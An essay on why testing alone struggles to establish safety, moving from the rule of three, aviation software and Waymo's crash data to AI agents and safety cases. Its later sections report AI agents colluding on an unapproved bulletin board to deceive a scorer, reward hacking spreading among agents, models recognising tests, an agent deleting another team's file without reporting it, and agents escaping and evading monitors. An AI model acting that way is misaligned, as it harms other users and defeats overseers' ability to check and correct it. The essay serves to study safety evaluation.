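Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for them, recommends the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, the surgeon can be 95% confident that its probability is no higher than 3/n.

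Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives it in a few lines. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently, its chance of a clean record over n trials is again (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

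If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. If there is one failure in the 3,000 trials, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

Testing can support a guarantee about a system that nobody understands, as long as the assumptions hold. The number of trials limits how strong that guarantee can be.

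### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers often want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish reliability at this level. It also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and then extrapolate, but this still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one can work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are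 independent, they will fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But teams often make the same mistake on the same hard case. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the two fail together once in 10 million hours, and finding that out would again take an enormous amount of testing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

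Airliners rely on software anyway, partly because engineers know more about the software than its test record shows. The rule of three doesn't use this extra knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that statisticians should use it, and that leaving it out to be cautious can backfire.

For example, suppose an engineer has studied a program's design and thinks there is a 90% chance that it almost never fails. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a bug that makes it fail once in 1,000 trials. It then passes 3,000 trials. A program with the bug had only a 5% chance of doing that, so the probability of the bug falls to:

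(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.55%

She can be more than 99% confident that the program almost never fails, after 3,000 trials instead of billions. But most of that confidence came from studying the design. The trials were good at detecting the one bug she suspected, but would probably have missed a bug that causes a failure once in a million trials.

### Driverless cars

A self-driving car is the closest case so far of a learned system that had to be safe as well as good on average. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads at the time had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more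 than 12 years.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of test driving, depending on what a company wanted to show. The easy case assumes that nobody dies during the test. Some of these distances would have taken fleets of that period hundreds of years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate that the cars were safe before the public used them.

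Waymo put its cars on the road without that demonstration and collected the miles there. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the company's latest figures, which cover more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026. EVwire reports how many crashes Waymo says its cars avoided. Together, the percentages and the avoided crashes imply roughly these totals:

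| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human drivers on surface streets, excluding motorways. The human rates come from the same areas and period, and the comparison counts every crash, whoever caused it.

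The difference is too large to be luck, even with only three serious crashes. With three failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.75, so Waymo's true average for the same distance could plausibly be as high as 7.75 serious crashes. That would still be 84% below the human figure, if that figure is right.

The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 220 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3/220,000,000, or about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate Kalra and Paddock started from. Their conclusion still holds for deaths ten years later.

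Some of the criticism concerns the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, explains that regulators set up the national crash database mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash. Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete too.

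Choosing a fair human baseline is also hard. People often don't report a scraped bumper, whereas a driverless car records everything. Waymo (2023) proposed counting only the kinds of crash that people would normally report, and adjusting for factors such as road type, weather and time of day. Each adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo has a stake in the result. The human average also includes drunk drivers, so a driverless car can be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a careful one.

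These criticisms could change the percentages, but those figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets where they run.

### Why this worked for cars

Waymo could measure safety because cars have many minor crashes for each fatal one. About 155 injury crashes are enough to estimate a rate. The same mistakes, such as braking too late, cause both minor and fatal crashes, so engineers could learn about the fatal ones from the minor ones.

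People have been driving for more than a century, and police and insurers keep records of crashes. "Safe enough" could therefore be defined as having fewer crashes than human drivers.

Waymo also expanded gradually. In early 2023 it reported that its first million driverless miles had included two collisions that met the threshold for a police report. By that December it had passed 7 million miles and calculated that its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A million miles without a death would have shown only that the death rate was probably below 3 per million miles, a limit about 275 times the human rate. During those first million miles, the public was relying on other evidence and on the fact that one bad crash could hurt only a few people before Waymo took the cars off the road.

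Waymo's engineers supplemented the learned driver with backup brakes and steering and a separate system for avoiding collisions. Hand-written rules can also make a car stop when a sensor fails, much as the safety program brakes a warehouse robot whatever its planner does.

Advanced AI has fewer of these advantages. There is no human baseline for how often an AI system tries to escape its developers' control. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. Developers can learn from models' small failures, such as cheating on a task, but a system that intended to seize power would have a reason to avoid minor offences that might expose it.

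### What the rule of three takes for granted

The rule of three also depends on assumptions that are easier to satisfy for a car than for a language model.

The bound holds only if the cases in testing resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Waymo's miles come from real streets with real passengers, so they automatically resemble the next million miles in the same city, but a developer who tests a model before releasing it has to guess what people will ask. The system also has to stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor points out that even the best-case calculation assumes that nothing changes, so that all the evidence stays relevant. The contributor still finds the calculation useful because it shows when a claim is too optimistic even under ideal conditions. Developers replace their models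 every few months, and 3,000 trials of the old model without a failure are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Testers also have to notice the failures. A car crash is hard to miss, but an AI agent may do a task dishonestly and produce something that looks fine. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or other language models to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Efroni plants ways of cheating in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted cheats, though an agent might find another way to cheat.

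Independent trials are harder to achieve with agents that can communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Counting their runs as 1,200 independent trials would have been seriously misleading.

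*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested the agents one at a time could therefore underestimate how often they would cheat as a team.

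The most troublesome assumption is that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Experiments support Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice a test. Since 2025, researchers have found that models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, and sometimes remark during a task that it looks artificial. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

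This doesn't mean that models usually behave well only for show. A model may recognise a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. But the possibility weakens the evidence from testing, as a change to the engineer's example shows. Suppose that she is worried about a system that would misbehave in use but recognises tests and always passes them. Such a system has a 100% chance of getting through 3,000 trials, the same as a safe one, so the probability that it is dangerous stays at:

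(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

Three billion trials would not lower it either. More realistic tests and monitoring in real use can help, though monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun.

### What a cheating rate does and doesn't bound

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

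OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

High rates are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs has a serious fault, even if the scenarios are unusual. A low rate shows that a model misbehaves less often than its rivals in these scenarios, so the tracker is useful for choosing between models. But a low rate is much weaker evidence about how often the model will misbehave elsewhere.

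The number of scenarios limits how much anyone can infer. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which shows how consistent a model is but not what it would do in scenarios outside the test. Suppose a model cheated in none of the 25 scenarios. By the rule of three, it might still be prone to cheat in up to 3/25, or 12%, of scenarios of the same kind. That bound holds only if the 25 are a random sample of such scenarios. Most everyday tasks probably give a model less reason to cheat, so the usual rate of cheating may be lower than the tracker's, but the tracker can't show by how much.

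A test's result also depends on how carefully someone checks the runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and checked 1,518 runs individually. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved it. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Explicit warnings reduced cheating a lot but did not stop it, and a warning sometimes made four of the models cheat more.

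None of these rates bounds how often a model would do something worse than cheat. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs might never try to disable its monitoring, or it might try the first time it had a real chance.

### Safety cases

Engineers who can neither prove that a system is safe nor test it enough to show that it is often write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of using the system in a particular way is acceptable, with evidence for each step. The evidence can include test results, facts about the design and formal proofs about some of the parts.

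A simplified case for an AI agent that works inside a sandbox might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to escape in at most 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs with no attempt |
| The sandbox fails to contain at most 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 staged attempts, all contained |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 escapes | 3,000 staged escapes, all detected |

Multiplying the three rates gives one undetected escape in a billion runs, after just 9,000 trials, but the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitor, and one that recognises tests may have deliberately held back during them. In the worst case, the same rare agent defeats every layer, and the combined rate is no better than 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to relying on separately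 written programs.

A proof can strengthen part of such a case. If somebody proves that the sandbox's software blocks every connection to the internet, that part no longer depends on whether the testers thought of the same tricks as the agent. But the guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the staff are true.

After its agents' escapes, OpenAI committed to moving in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced them as part of a wider system of safeguards, with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before public release. The Japanese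 news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds.

These stages resemble Waymo's gradual expansion, and they should catch many ordinary failures while few people are exposed to them. They help less against a model that behaves well until it has more freedom.

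OpenAI acknowledges that a safety case for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody planned. The developer of a more capable model can argue only from weaker models, whereas a regulator can compare a new aircraft with decades of similar ones.

Critics of safety cases in older industries also object that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this encourages them to collect evidence of safety when they should be looking for ways the system could fail. A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that a competently prepared safety case would have identified the fire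 risk and prevented the accident, but that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

Independent reviewers are the usual remedy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The reviewers may well notice hazards that the company's staff have overlooked or would rather not find. But they will still have to judge the models largely from tests, and a model that can recognise a developer's test may be able to recognise theirs.
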